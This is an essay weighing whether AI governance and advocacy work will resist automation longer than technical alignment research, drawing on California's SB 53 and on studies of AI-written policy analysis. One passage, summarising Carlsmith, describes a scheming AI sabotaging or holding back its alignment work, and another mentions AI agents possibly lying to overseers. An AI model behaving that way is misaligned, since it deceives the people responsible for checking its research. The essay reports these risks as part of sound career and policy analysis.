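# Whether governance and political work resist automation better than technical research

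## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It includes technical research and governance. Fortune (2026) defines alignment as ensuring that AI models follow human intentions and adhere to human values. Technical alignment research is the scientific and engineering work towards that goal, such as training methods, tests for deception, and tools for reading what goes on inside a model. Governance is the work on the rules, institutions and agreements that steer AI, including a think tank's report on licensing, a lobbyist's meeting with a senator, and the senator's vote.

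People who want to reduce the risks of AI have to decide where to put their careers and money, which is harder now that AI systems do some of the research themselves. Some argue that people should move to governance because AI will soon do much of the technical work. They expect governance to need people for longer because it depends on trust, institutions and legitimacy, meaning people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to bind them. Others reply that most governance work is reading, writing and persuading, and that AI will take it over just as fast.

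### The plan to automate alignment research

The first half of that disagreement starts from plans that AI companies have stated openly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company already has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could also work on safety and alignment. Anthropic has had its Claude models search for fixes to ten kinds of alignment failure, and might one day want Claude to align its own stronger successors. Google DeepMind, however, regards automated alignment research as a supporting tool rather than the central goal, according to The Decoder.

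In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why people might want to automate this work. Working out how to build a superintelligent system safely may take a huge amount of labour, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, they will run out of time. Carlsmith therefore proposes an intermediate goal, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Jan Leike), meaning AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier, and that it could then help with the remaining work. He expects empirical research, which experiments can check, to be automated first. He expects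 conceptual research to be harder to automate, because people can do little more than think about whether an answer is right.

### Four kinds of governance work

Policy analysis means finding, comparing and drafting policy options, and gathering evidence for them. In June 2025, for example, a group of experts published a report for California's governor on how the state should regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.

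Advocacy means trying to get decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy, and it includes lobbying. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety advocacy* describes it as mostly finding shared interests and building coalitions around them, with good arguments as only one part of the work. In 2025, child-safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups formed such a coalition and defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

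Authoritative decisions are acts that bind other people, such as a legislator's vote, a governor's signature, or a ruling by a court or regulator. When OpenAI sought to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, advocacy groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but only the attorneys general could impose conditions, which they did.

Technical AI governance is technical work that supports rules, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, accounting for computing power and drafting standards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Setting that threshold and measuring whether a model exceeds it are both technical work. The state's Department of Technology must advise every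 year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition needs updating.

Jobs rarely match these kinds of work exactly. 80,000 Hours lists two typical posts at advocacy organisations that differ in this way: a general counsel who drafts bill text, which is policy analysis, and a government-affairs lead who maintains relationships with congressional staff. A forecast about "advocacy jobs" could be right about one post and wrong about the other.

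### One bill from idea to statute

SB 53, which grew out of a failed bill, also shows how the kinds of work follow one another. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, helped carry it through the legislature against fierce industry opposition, and that work was largely personal dealing. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months after its introduction, a formal decision that rested with one person.

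Newsom then convened the expert group. Writing its report was text work, but the text alone does not explain the report's effect. 80,000 Hours credits the panel with giving Wiener a template and political credibility for a second attempt, and that credibility presumably owed much to the governor's request for the advice.

Wiener introduced the new bill as a placeholder before the report came out. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025) dates its introduction to 7 January 2025 and its passage through the Senate to 28 May. In July, after the report was published, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added more of the report's recommendations to the bill. Developers would have to disclose the capability thresholds they used, and a firm would count as a large developer only if its annual revenue was above $100 million, which spared start-ups. Drafting those clauses was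 again text work, while the committee's 10–0 vote was a formal decision.

What happened next is hard to reconstruct because so much of it was personal dealing. The Assembly's appropriations committee considered the bill and 260 others behind closed doors, and advanced it in a weaker form on 29 August. Dozens more deletions and additions followed a week later. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Between July and the final text, the bill lost its requirement for independent audits and its whistleblower protection for contractors, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold rose to $500 million. The number of casualties that defines a catastrophe dropped from 100 to 50 after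 an Assembly member questioned the higher figure in a hearing. "We had to pick a number," Mebust recalled. When the newspaper asked who had made the individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

A language model could have written those amendments in minutes, but it took weeks to find out which version the governor would sign and how hard the companies would fight it.

The last steps were formal decisions. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records an Assembly vote of 59–7 on 12 September and a Senate vote of 29–8 the next day to accept the Assembly's changes. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, about nineteen months after Wiener introduced the first bill.

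### Exposure, automation and the extra person

A job's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could speed up greatly. Automation means that AI does a task without a person also doing it, and a job is partially automated when this is true of some of its tasks but not others. Writers on the subject easily confuse these terms, so an invented example may help.

Suppose a legislative aide's week consists of ten tasks of equal length, and AI could greatly speed up six of them. Her job's exposure is 60%, whether or not she uses AI. If she hands the constituent mail and the bill summaries to a model and stops looking at them, AI has partially automated her job by taking over two of the ten tasks. It has fully automated the job only when it does all ten without her. Even high exposure may free less time than expected. If the six exposed tasks took no time at all, the other four would still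 fill two-fifths of her original week, so she could do at most two and a half times as much work. Those four tasks are the bottleneck, meaning the part of the work that limits her total output however much the rest speeds up.

OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Its agents now work on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but a human intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks of this length that they completed successfully over six months of 2026. By the strict definition, AI has sped those tasks up but not automated them. People at OpenAI also still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

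Much of the disagreement about governance comes from running together three questions that can have different answers for the same task.

- Can AI do it?
- Will people let AI do it?
- Once AI does it, does an extra person still add anything?

A model may be able to do a task that it isn't permitted to do. It could have read SB 53 and chosen yes or no in seconds, but it had no seat in the Assembly, so its choice would not have counted. Nothing comparable stops a trade association from having a model write its letter of opposition. The answer to the first question therefore largely settles the second for drafting and research, but settles very little for votes and signatures.

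Someone choosing a career needs to know whether an extra person would add value, and neither of the other questions answers that. A person can still add value to work that AI does. Carlsmith points out that the safety of automated alignment research could depend on human supervision even when the AI is well beyond human level, and that supervisors need not slow the work down if they step in only when they see a problem. A task can also be closed to AI and have no room for another person. The roll calls on SB 53 account for 80 Assembly members and 40 senators, and there is one governor, so someone who leaves a laboratory for politics does not add a vote. They can win a seat that somebody else would have held, or they can try to influence the people who hold the seats. The second option is policy analysis or advocacy, which no formal rule stops AI from doing.

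### The argument for moving

With those distinctions in place, the case for shifting effort runs as follows.

1. AI will soon do much of the technical research on alignment.
2. Over the same period, AI will do less of the work of governance.
3. An extra person will therefore add more in governance than in technical research.
4. So people should move from technical research to governance.

Parts of it appear in writing with other aims. The forum post *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that if companies plan to hand alignment work to AIs, we should discount the value of people doing it. It also mentions calming the race between AI laboratories as a job that seems hard to delegate. But this is an aside in a defence of research on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), and the post does not recommend changing fields.

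The claim about technical research is false if AI cannot do the work, or can do it only much later than the companies expect. It is also false if AI has the ability but nobody manages to use it safely. Carlsmith describes several ways this could happen. People might be unable to tell good conceptual research from bad. A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues power against its overseers' wishes, might sabotage its results or hold back its best work. The field might also be too young to supply enough examples and expert feedback for training.

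The claim about governance is a comparison, so it fails if AI automates policy analysis and advocacy as quickly as technical research. This would be true even if only humans ever voted and signed, since votes and signatures take up very little of the time people spend on governance. Personal dealings matter more, and August 2025 in Sacramento suggests there are a lot of them. Carlsmith's distinction is also relevant, because he groups some forms of political debate with philosophy as subjects where people have no strong way to check an answer. If weak checks slow the automation of conceptual research, they might also slow the automation of policy analysis. I expect them to slow the automation of advocacy less, because a message can succeed without anyone having verified it.

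Even if both claims are true, conclusions about an extra person's value may not follow from them. That value is marginal value, the amount that one more person adds, and the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to it. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of alignment research, but the last tenth, such as judging which results to trust, still needed people. That tenth would be the bottleneck, and another competent person there might be worth more than before. (Economists would describe this in terms of comparative advantage, being relatively better at one task than at others, compared with another worker or machine.) Governance has bottlenecks too, and adding people does not ease some of them. Lawmakers and their staff have limited time, and 80,000 Hours warns that a single badly run meeting can damage other groups' access or credibility.

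The advice to move needs more than a difference in marginal value. It fails for a researcher who would be bad at politics, and 80,000 Hours thinks the skills of a good advocate can differ from those of a good researcher. It also fails if too many people follow it. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, said that many safety researchers at AI companies should, on the margin, leave and join governments, but that it would probably be bad if all of them did. He reasons that the companies already employ many such people, so each one adds less there than they would in a government. This reason doesn't depend on automation, so anyone who accepts it can agree with the fourth line of the argument and reject the first two. Irving also wants researchers to bring their technical knowledge to governments, which is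 a smaller change of work than the argument suggests.

Timing also complicates the advice. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without the right background might first spend a year in a job such as legislative staffing or public relations. California's law took two bills and about nineteen months from the introduction of SB 1047, even with an experienced senator behind both bills. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A researcher who starts retraining at the end of 2026 would give up much of the time in which human technical research still matters most, according to the forecast the argument relies on.

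## The view that governance work will stay human for longer

Anthony DiGiovanni's forum post *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* calls race dynamics hard to delegate. It replies to people who see little point in doing s-risk research now because they think aligned AIs could do it later. DiGiovanni answers that the same reasoning counts against alignment research. If AIs that pose little risk of seizing power can help with research, they can help with alignment too, and the AI companies plan to use them that way.

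DiGiovanni still sees reasons for people to do some of both kinds of research. Doing the research teaches them to recognise good work and produces examples for training AI. Their results help decision-makers judge how hard the problem is, and so whether to hold some systems back. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, mistakes in the initial human input could carry through to all later generations.

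One reader replied that they did discount alignment research "for exactly this reason", and also seems to agree with DiGiovanni that people overstate how much more difference alignment work makes than s-risk work. The reply does not mention race dynamics, so it supports discounting technical research but not the claim that governance is different. DiGiovanni makes that claim in a single sentence, saying that reducing races between AI labs "seems pretty hard to delegate to AIs", and does not explain why. His demand for consistency also applies to governance, because if AI can write a good report on licensing, the value of a person writing one falls too.

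In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, lists "getting things done in government" among six groups of skills that he expects to gain value. He means knowing whom to talk to and how to frame a proposal so that it passes. "Citizens want real people making decisions," he writes, and he expects governments to adopt AI slowly because they face little market competition. He also thinks AI will struggle for longer with work such as political strategy, where success takes years to judge. However, he expects many civil service jobs to disappear, and his article is general career advice that does not compare governance with alignment research.

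People who think governance will stay human for longer usually give four reasons. Political acts need human authority, relationships take years to build, institutions follow their own schedules, and politics rarely provides the quick, checkable feedback that AI learns from.

### Human decision-makers

Todd argues that because decision-makers will be people, skill at getting decisions out of them will stay valuable. Human authority protects votes and signatures from automation, but it keeps advocates in work only if decision-makers also prefer to hear from a person. A senator who must cast her own vote can still get her briefing from a language model and let another model choose which lobbyists she meets.

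Todd himself is unsure how long such preferences will last. Most couples would rather have live musicians at their wedding, he observes, but most use a recording because it costs less. He makes a similar point about judges. If an AI could decide cases almost instantly and for almost nothing, and had a record of being more accurate and impartial, insisting on a human judge would make the courts slower, more expensive and worse. Society might not accept that cost. (Whether it should is a question about legitimacy.)

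These protected tasks can also employ only a limited number of people. Todd cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise indefinitely if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, because everyone ends up doing that 1%. Political office can't absorb everyone in this way, because the number of seats is fixed. For someone leaving technical research, the case for governance therefore depends mostly on related work, such as advising, persuading and organising.

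### Relationships

Much governance work depends on personal relationships. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." But the four sample jobs in its review of advocacy careers rely on relationships to very different degrees.

The government-affairs lead depends most on relationships, since the job is to build and maintain trust with officials, congressional staff or senior people at AI companies. An organising director recruits and manages volunteers, plans protests and phone campaigns, and sets up local chapters. AI could write the call scripts and run the mailing list, but people may be more willing to turn up to a protest for someone they know. A communications adviser turns research into press releases, social media posts and messages for lawmakers. A model can produce most of this text, though a journalist may still want a person to call.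 The general counsel drafts and reviews bills, which is even more exposed to automation, and also handles the organisation's own legal compliance, where a person may have to take responsibility for the advice.

The history of SB 53 suggests that relationships can matter more than a bill's text. According to 80,000 Hours, much of the coalition built during the fight over SB 1047 carried over to SB 53 and made that bill's fast passage possible. A newcomer with a better draft in January 2025 would not have had that coalition. This is decent evidence that trust is valuable and slow to build, but weaker evidence that only people can build it, since the history includes no attempt to do so with an AI system.

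Slow trust-building also makes it harder for researchers to move into political work. 80,000 Hours reports that advocacy groups often want to hire people who have been on the government side of meetings about a bill, and that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse. A researcher may therefore need to start in a junior government job. But Todd recommends the standard routes into policy only to people who think they can get beyond entry-level and routine analysis positions, and he says AI is reducing the value of the entry-level work that used to train future leaders. If he is right, the political work that best resists automation is hard for newcomers to reach.

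DiGiovanni's own example, the race between AI labs, raises another difficulty. Organising employees to influence their lab may be hard to delegate and still become less useful. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that, by 80,000 Hours' account, halted the company's use of AI for military targeting. (Google has since announced full cooperation with the US government on all lawful uses of its models.) 80,000 Hours attributes this kind of leverage to the employees' rare talent. As AI takes over more of the labs' research, threats to resign will probably carry less weight.

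### Slow institutions

SB 53 existed as a placeholder from January 2025, but 80,000 Hours says the governor's office was largely uninvolved until August, when it stepped in to broker the final terms before the legislative deadline. Faster drafting in March would not have made those negotiations start earlier.

The slow pace of governance is very weak evidence that people, rather than AI, will keep doing the tasks involved, because waiting is not work. Suppose a committee needs two days of analysis and then takes six months to schedule a hearing. AI could do the analysis, and the six-month wait would not give anyone a job. A fixed calendar does limit how quickly AI can change policy, which is a reason to start early.

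Slow adoption is better evidence that AI will do less of the work of governance, at least inside government. If an agency takes years to approve an AI tool, its staff will go on doing themselves what the tool could have done. This doesn't apply to think tanks, lobbying firms or the policy teams of AI companies, which can use new models as soon as they like. Todd also warns that an AI able to work like a remote employee could spread much faster than earlier technologies, because organisations would not have to redesign their work around it.

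### Weak feedback

Todd's argument about feedback starts from how companies train recent models. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a grade, and training then adjusts the system to make high grades more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check many answers immediately. Political strategy involves many judgement calls with no obviously correct answer, and the results may take years.

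Advocates have the same trouble judging their own work. 80,000 Hours says there are sometimes a dozen opportunities to kill a bill, and that when one passes, several groups may claim part of the credit. If the people involved can't tell which meeting mattered, a company will struggle to grade a model on it. But weak feedback slows learning for human advocates as well as AI, so the human advantage has to come from somewhere else, most likely from tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but cannot fully write down. 80,000 Hours describes an understanding of how legislatures make decisions as closely held knowledge of this sort. Intense negotiations shaped the terms of SB 53, for example, but a model trained on the public record would learn about the amendments and not the bargaining behind them.

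Part of Todd's case is already out of date. In June 2025 he wrote that AI could do software tasks of about one hour, and OpenAI's agents now work on tasks of four to eight hours. A task's length alone is therefore poor protection from automation, and the difficulty of checking the result looks like a more durable barrier.

The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, offers a more detailed test. He argues that AI automates a research task sooner when:

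- people can check the output cheaply;
- the task is well specified;
- feedback comes quickly;
- there is plenty of training data for that type of work;
- the task draws on few different fields.

Africa developed this list for alignment research, but it also applies to governance. Comparing the reporting rules in twenty state bills does well on nearly every item, while deciding whether to give up SB 53's audit requirement to keep the bill alive does badly on all of them. Wiener's team made that concession in the summer of 2025, and nobody can test whether the bill would have survived without it.

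Alignment research also contains both kinds of task, which is a problem for the governance argument. Africa suspects that judging which research directions are worth pursuing will be the last part of his own team's work to be automated. Todd also puts research taste, the ability to tell which questions are promising, among the hardest skills to automate. Weak feedback is therefore a good reason to expect strategic work to stay human for longer than routine work in both fields. It supports the same conclusion about governance over technical research only if governance has more strategic work, or needs more people to do it, and neither writer tries to measure this.

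The best reasons to think governance work will stay human for longer are that it relies on relationships and that governments are slow to adopt new technology. These reasons make the claim plausible for government-affairs work and jobs inside public agencies. They support it much less for policy analysis at a think tank, where a technical researcher would probably find it easiest to start.

### Other arguments for working on governance

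80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* reports that many people with technical track records are choosing governance because they think they can make a bigger difference there. It cites a growing number of jobs, governments that are more ready to act, a field that is less developed than technical safety research, and industry efforts to block policies that would reduce risk. These could all be good reasons to move even if AI automated governance and technical research at the same speed.

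Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that AI governance in the United States had too many researchers and too few advocates. Using public websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He calls this ratio backwards. He argues that AI companies have bad incentives because they keep most of the profit from an early release while the public bears most of the risk. He thinks changing those incentives takes political pressure, and that another paper adds little when there are so few advocates, because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective.

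The count is rough. Green-Lowe made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance, and he has not published the list. The count also leaves out technical alignment researchers, so it supports turning governance researchers into advocates, but not leaving technical work. He discusses AI agents doing alignment research only to warn against relying on them, partly because people might not know whether agents smarter than themselves were telling the truth.

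The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to favour governance because it was pessimistic about alignment, which it had worked on since about 2003. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought the alignment field very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings in 2023 than MIRI expected, which gave it some hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One staff member dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that more of it should support regulation, for example through work on safety standards. MIRI was still calling for international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence the following year (MIRI,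 2025), and in October 2026 it updated a memo on China's willingness to engage on global AI governance.

MIRI's reasoning is hard to combine with the automation argument. People who make the automation argument expect AI to do much of the technical research on alignment soon, whereas MIRI turned to policy because it expected that research to come too late. If automated research starts solving the hard parts of alignment, the automation argument gets stronger and MIRI's reason for preferring policy gets weaker, and if automated research fails, the reverse happens. Both arguments support working on governance, but they are not two independent reasons to do so.

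## The view that policy analysis and advocacy will be automated just as fast

People who hold this view accept the forecast that AI will soon do open-ended research, and they apply it to governance too. If a system can read a literature, run an analysis and write up the results, it should also be able to compare five countries' licensing rules and write a memo about them. Anyone who expects AI to do most alignment research but not most policy analysis has to explain why policy analysis would be harder to automate.

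Governance also consists largely of text, which suits language models. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* describes civic life as formally taking place in language, since people write legislation and candidates campaign with words. A think-tank analyst mostly reads bills, compares them and writes about them, and an advocate produces testimony, op-eds and letters. The argument requires most of the hours in governance work to go into text, which seems likely for think tanks and less likely for government-affairs staff. (Occupational exposure scores give a rough check on this.)

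### Reading and sorting

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Among the Agents* (2026) that he had used coding agents over the previous month to automate the gathering and analysis of all proposed state legislation on AI. He had also set up a chain of agents to collect, process and present data on manufacturing and industrial policy. When he is going to write about a bill, he said, the tracker is "no substitute for reading the bill."

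By the strict definition, Ball has automated the search for bills and the analysis of those he never writes about. For the bills he does write about, he has sped up the work but still does the reading himself. This is only one expert's account of his own work, but it fits the opposing view well, because the expert is still needed but tracking fifty legislatures, a natural job for a junior analyst, no longer takes a person.

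Document sorting is also being automated. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about 2 hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is still very little time for so many responses. The tool's results matched those of at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time.

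### The Romanian bills

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested a task closer to giving advice. They took 15 Romanian bills, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six commercial models a description of each bill's changes to the law, without the memorandum, and asked them to write the most likely memorandum. Each model did this five times per bill, producing 450 texts. Another language model compared every text with the real memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5 on coverage of the arguments, factual accuracy and overall closeness.

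Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged 4.63 or 4.64 for closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. Haiku, a small and cheap model, scored 4.45 for arguments but only 4.09 for facts, because it supported the right kinds of argument with invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because the text looks professional enough to discourage a busy staffer from checking it.

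The type of bill mattered too. Bills that carried out EU directives or amended procedures averaged 4.53 across the models, while a bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. Routine bills follow a template. The bill for the religious institution required guessing at a political reason, and the models produced a plausible but general one.

These scores are hard to interpret. The sample is small, and the judging model never gave a score below 3. It also tended to give longer texts higher scores (the correlation between length and closeness was 0.56), and the top models wrote roughly twice as much as the others. No human analyst attempted the same task, so there is no human baseline for a score of 4.6. An official memorandum contains only the reasons that a bill's sponsors are willing to print. The study is therefore good evidence that models can write the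 document an official expects to see, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether the bill is a good idea.

### AI memos against human ones

Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, ran the most direct comparison. They prepared briefing notes written by software alone, by people alone, and by software with a human editor. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes, and only one panel knew that software was involved. Safaei and Longo concluded that the software could not produce useful briefings on its own, though its notes might supplement an analyst's work. They expected the quality of its notes to improve significantly within a few years.

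The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, measured how long an evidence review takes with and without AI. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in early 2024, two junior researchers each reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Only one used AI tools.

| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
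|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI was 36 hours ahead at the first draft. The government departments that had commissioned the reviews thought this draft was weaker, and the extra revisions took up almost 9 of those hours. Revision grew from about 15% of the work to 30%, so the bottleneck was already moving from writing to checking. But with only one researcher on each side, the gap could reflect differences between the two researchers.

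A larger trial also had mixed results. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried three tools on 19 evidence products for the UK's Foreign Office and found them promising for early-stage research but of limited use on complex questions. The trial ended in April 2025, however, and results like these go out of date quickly. Avis and colleagues cite Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed for a literature review did not exist, and firmly advised against using it. Two years later, Haman and Školník repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it.

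Newer models do much better with human examiners. At the US Army War College, which trains senior officers, a faculty panel gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the college's comprehensive strategy examination, and both earned an A-minus. Further panels examined newer versions along with Claude and Grok, and no faculty member failed any of them. But an examination tests command of a syllabus, which is easier than advising someone who has to act on the advice.

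AI is still weak at original policy research. In the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, AI agents write whole papers on the effects of policies, from collecting the data to drafting the text. A language model then compares them blind with published papers from top economics journals, as *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April 2026. The AI papers averaged 1263 on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, and the human papers averaged 1743. By the standard Elo formula, an average AI paper would beat an average human one about 6% of the time.

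That is a severe test, because few people in AI governance could publish in those journals either. Zampa also found that the AI papers scored better on topics with a dense existing literature. The human papers did not show this pattern, though 41 is a small sample. If the finding holds, AI governance should be a hard subject for AI, because little of its literature is more than a few years old. But alignment research is young too, and Carlsmith raises the same worry about it, so the finding gives no reason to expect governance to be harder to automate than alignment.

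None of these experiments had serving officials choose between a current agent's memo and a think-tank analyst's. The best guess from the available evidence is that agents can already produce a competent summary or options paper but still fall well short of the best original research.

### The value of an extra analyst

AI can make an additional analyst less valuable without replacing any current staff. Suppose a think tank has one senior expert and two assistants who track legislation. If AI agents take over the tracking, the expert is as busy as before and the assistants may keep their jobs, but the think tank has little reason to hire a third assistant.

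Legal work is a parallel case. Junior lawyers at Quinn Emanuel used to spend days researching and writing memos, and senior lawyers then used some of the material in their briefs. Kercher, a lawyer there, told Fortune (2025) that AI had let the firm "invert" this process and that an older Claude model wrote better than most of his junior colleagues.

Making researchers more productive can also increase the demand for them. In the Roots of Progress Institute's *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, the political scientist Andy Hall says he has built a new lab around AI agents and hired fellows from several countries. Each fellow has a subscription to the coding tool Claude Code and studies how AI is affecting governance and politics. Hall wanted more people because each could now do much more. A researcher who is good at choosing questions might therefore still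 find work in policy analysis, at least while there are more good questions than people to pursue them.

But AI governance may not need more analysis. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* argues that a think tank's influence often comes from its closeness to power rather than the quality of its reports. Its example is Britain's Centre for Policy Studies, which has written the same type of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative party are in government. Green-Lowe's count of 3.6 governance researchers for each advocate also suggests that the field isn't short of analysis. If both are right, an extra report was of little use even before AI could write it.

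Think tanks have been slower to change than Ball. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), a study of UK think tanks, found that they used AI for menial tasks and for publicising their work, while people still came up with the ideas and formulated the policies. That could be because the tools aren't good enough or because habits change slowly. Slow habits offer less protection against automation, since a newer organisation can start without them.

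### Advocacy

Advocacy aimed at the public looks at least as exposed to automation as analysis does. Lucau and Voicu cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues with more than 19,000 participants, in which all seven leading models tested were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

The evidence doesn't extend to dealing with officials. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, expects AI to change policy-making extensively, but thinks officials' use of judgement to get things done among Whitehall's competing interests is relatively unaffected for now. The August 2025 bargaining over SB 53 was this kind of work. The forecast that automation will come as fast as in technical research is therefore reasonable for a communications adviser's job but doubtful for a government-affairs lead's.

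### Memos that nobody can mark

A memo recommending a policy is easy to produce and hard to check because it has no agreed right answer. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, used Claude to develop a proposal for a 10% charge on payments for drugs licensed from China, and built a website for it. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Adventures in Vibecoding Policy* that he felt he had cracked policymaking, and then sent the site to some friends. A think-tanker replied that raising drug prices would be politically unpopular. A friend in the biotech business pointed out that future deals would price in the charge, leaving European companies better placed to license the drugs. Both objections were only a sentence or two long, but they came from people who knew the field.

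A reader can catch an invented article number by looking it up, but can't look up whether a charge on drug licences would work. Research ideas can't be looked up either, but they are easier to test. *AI Sounds Right. That's the Problem* summarises a Stanford trial in which blind reviewers rated AI's research ideas above those of human experts. When 43 experts then spent more than 100 hours each carrying the ideas out, the AI ideas turned out worse than their ratings had suggested. A government can't test a licensing regime in 100 hours, so a policy idea that only sounds good can keep its high rating for years.

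Todd's point about weak feedback applies here, but developers can still train a model to give advice that readers like, and readers decide whether to use it. Organisations might also hold back from using AI after bad memos cause them problems, but only if someone notices the mistakes. Ball reads the bills he writes about, presumably because a mistake would appear under his name, but a think tank may never find out that its memo recommended the wrong threshold.

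The Behavioural Insights Team's trial shows how much a careful reader can miss. The two reviews had only 4 of 38 studies in common, yet the team judged both reference lists credible. The departments had noticed that the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and the team's report describes it as somewhat stilted, but stilted prose is much easier to spot than a missing study. Readers also miss such gaps in human analysts' work. Yeabsley (2025) reviewed 16 years of quality scores for written policy advice and found little sign of sustained improvement.

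So the lack of a right answer is a poor reason to expect policy analysis to stay human. It may even speed up automation, because an organisation that switches to AI memos gets little evidence that they are worse. It is a better reason to want a knowledgeable person to read the memos. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether social-science results can be reproduced, and found that AI-led teams did worse than teams that used AI as an assistant. A former alignment researcher could check the technical claims in a memo, but it is less clear that anyone would pay for this, since a think tank saves money straight away by skipping the check.

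## The view that technical research keeps human bottlenecks of its own

The case for moving to governance also depends on the claim that AI will soon do much of the technical research on alignment. Critics accept that AI can write the code and run the experiments, but they argue that people will still have to turn vague worries into questions that research can answer, and then judge whether the answers are right. If those tasks are the bottleneck, a good researcher who leaves for politics may be leaving the field where skilled people are scarcer.

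### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July 2026 and grouped them by type. Claude examined how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, but none of the measured work reached level 5.

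The trend is striking, even though Claude was grading itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it by the end of that year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess how AI assistance affected results. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

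METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is the most direct evidence against the critics. This finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The critics also don't expect a bottleneck in well-defined tasks.

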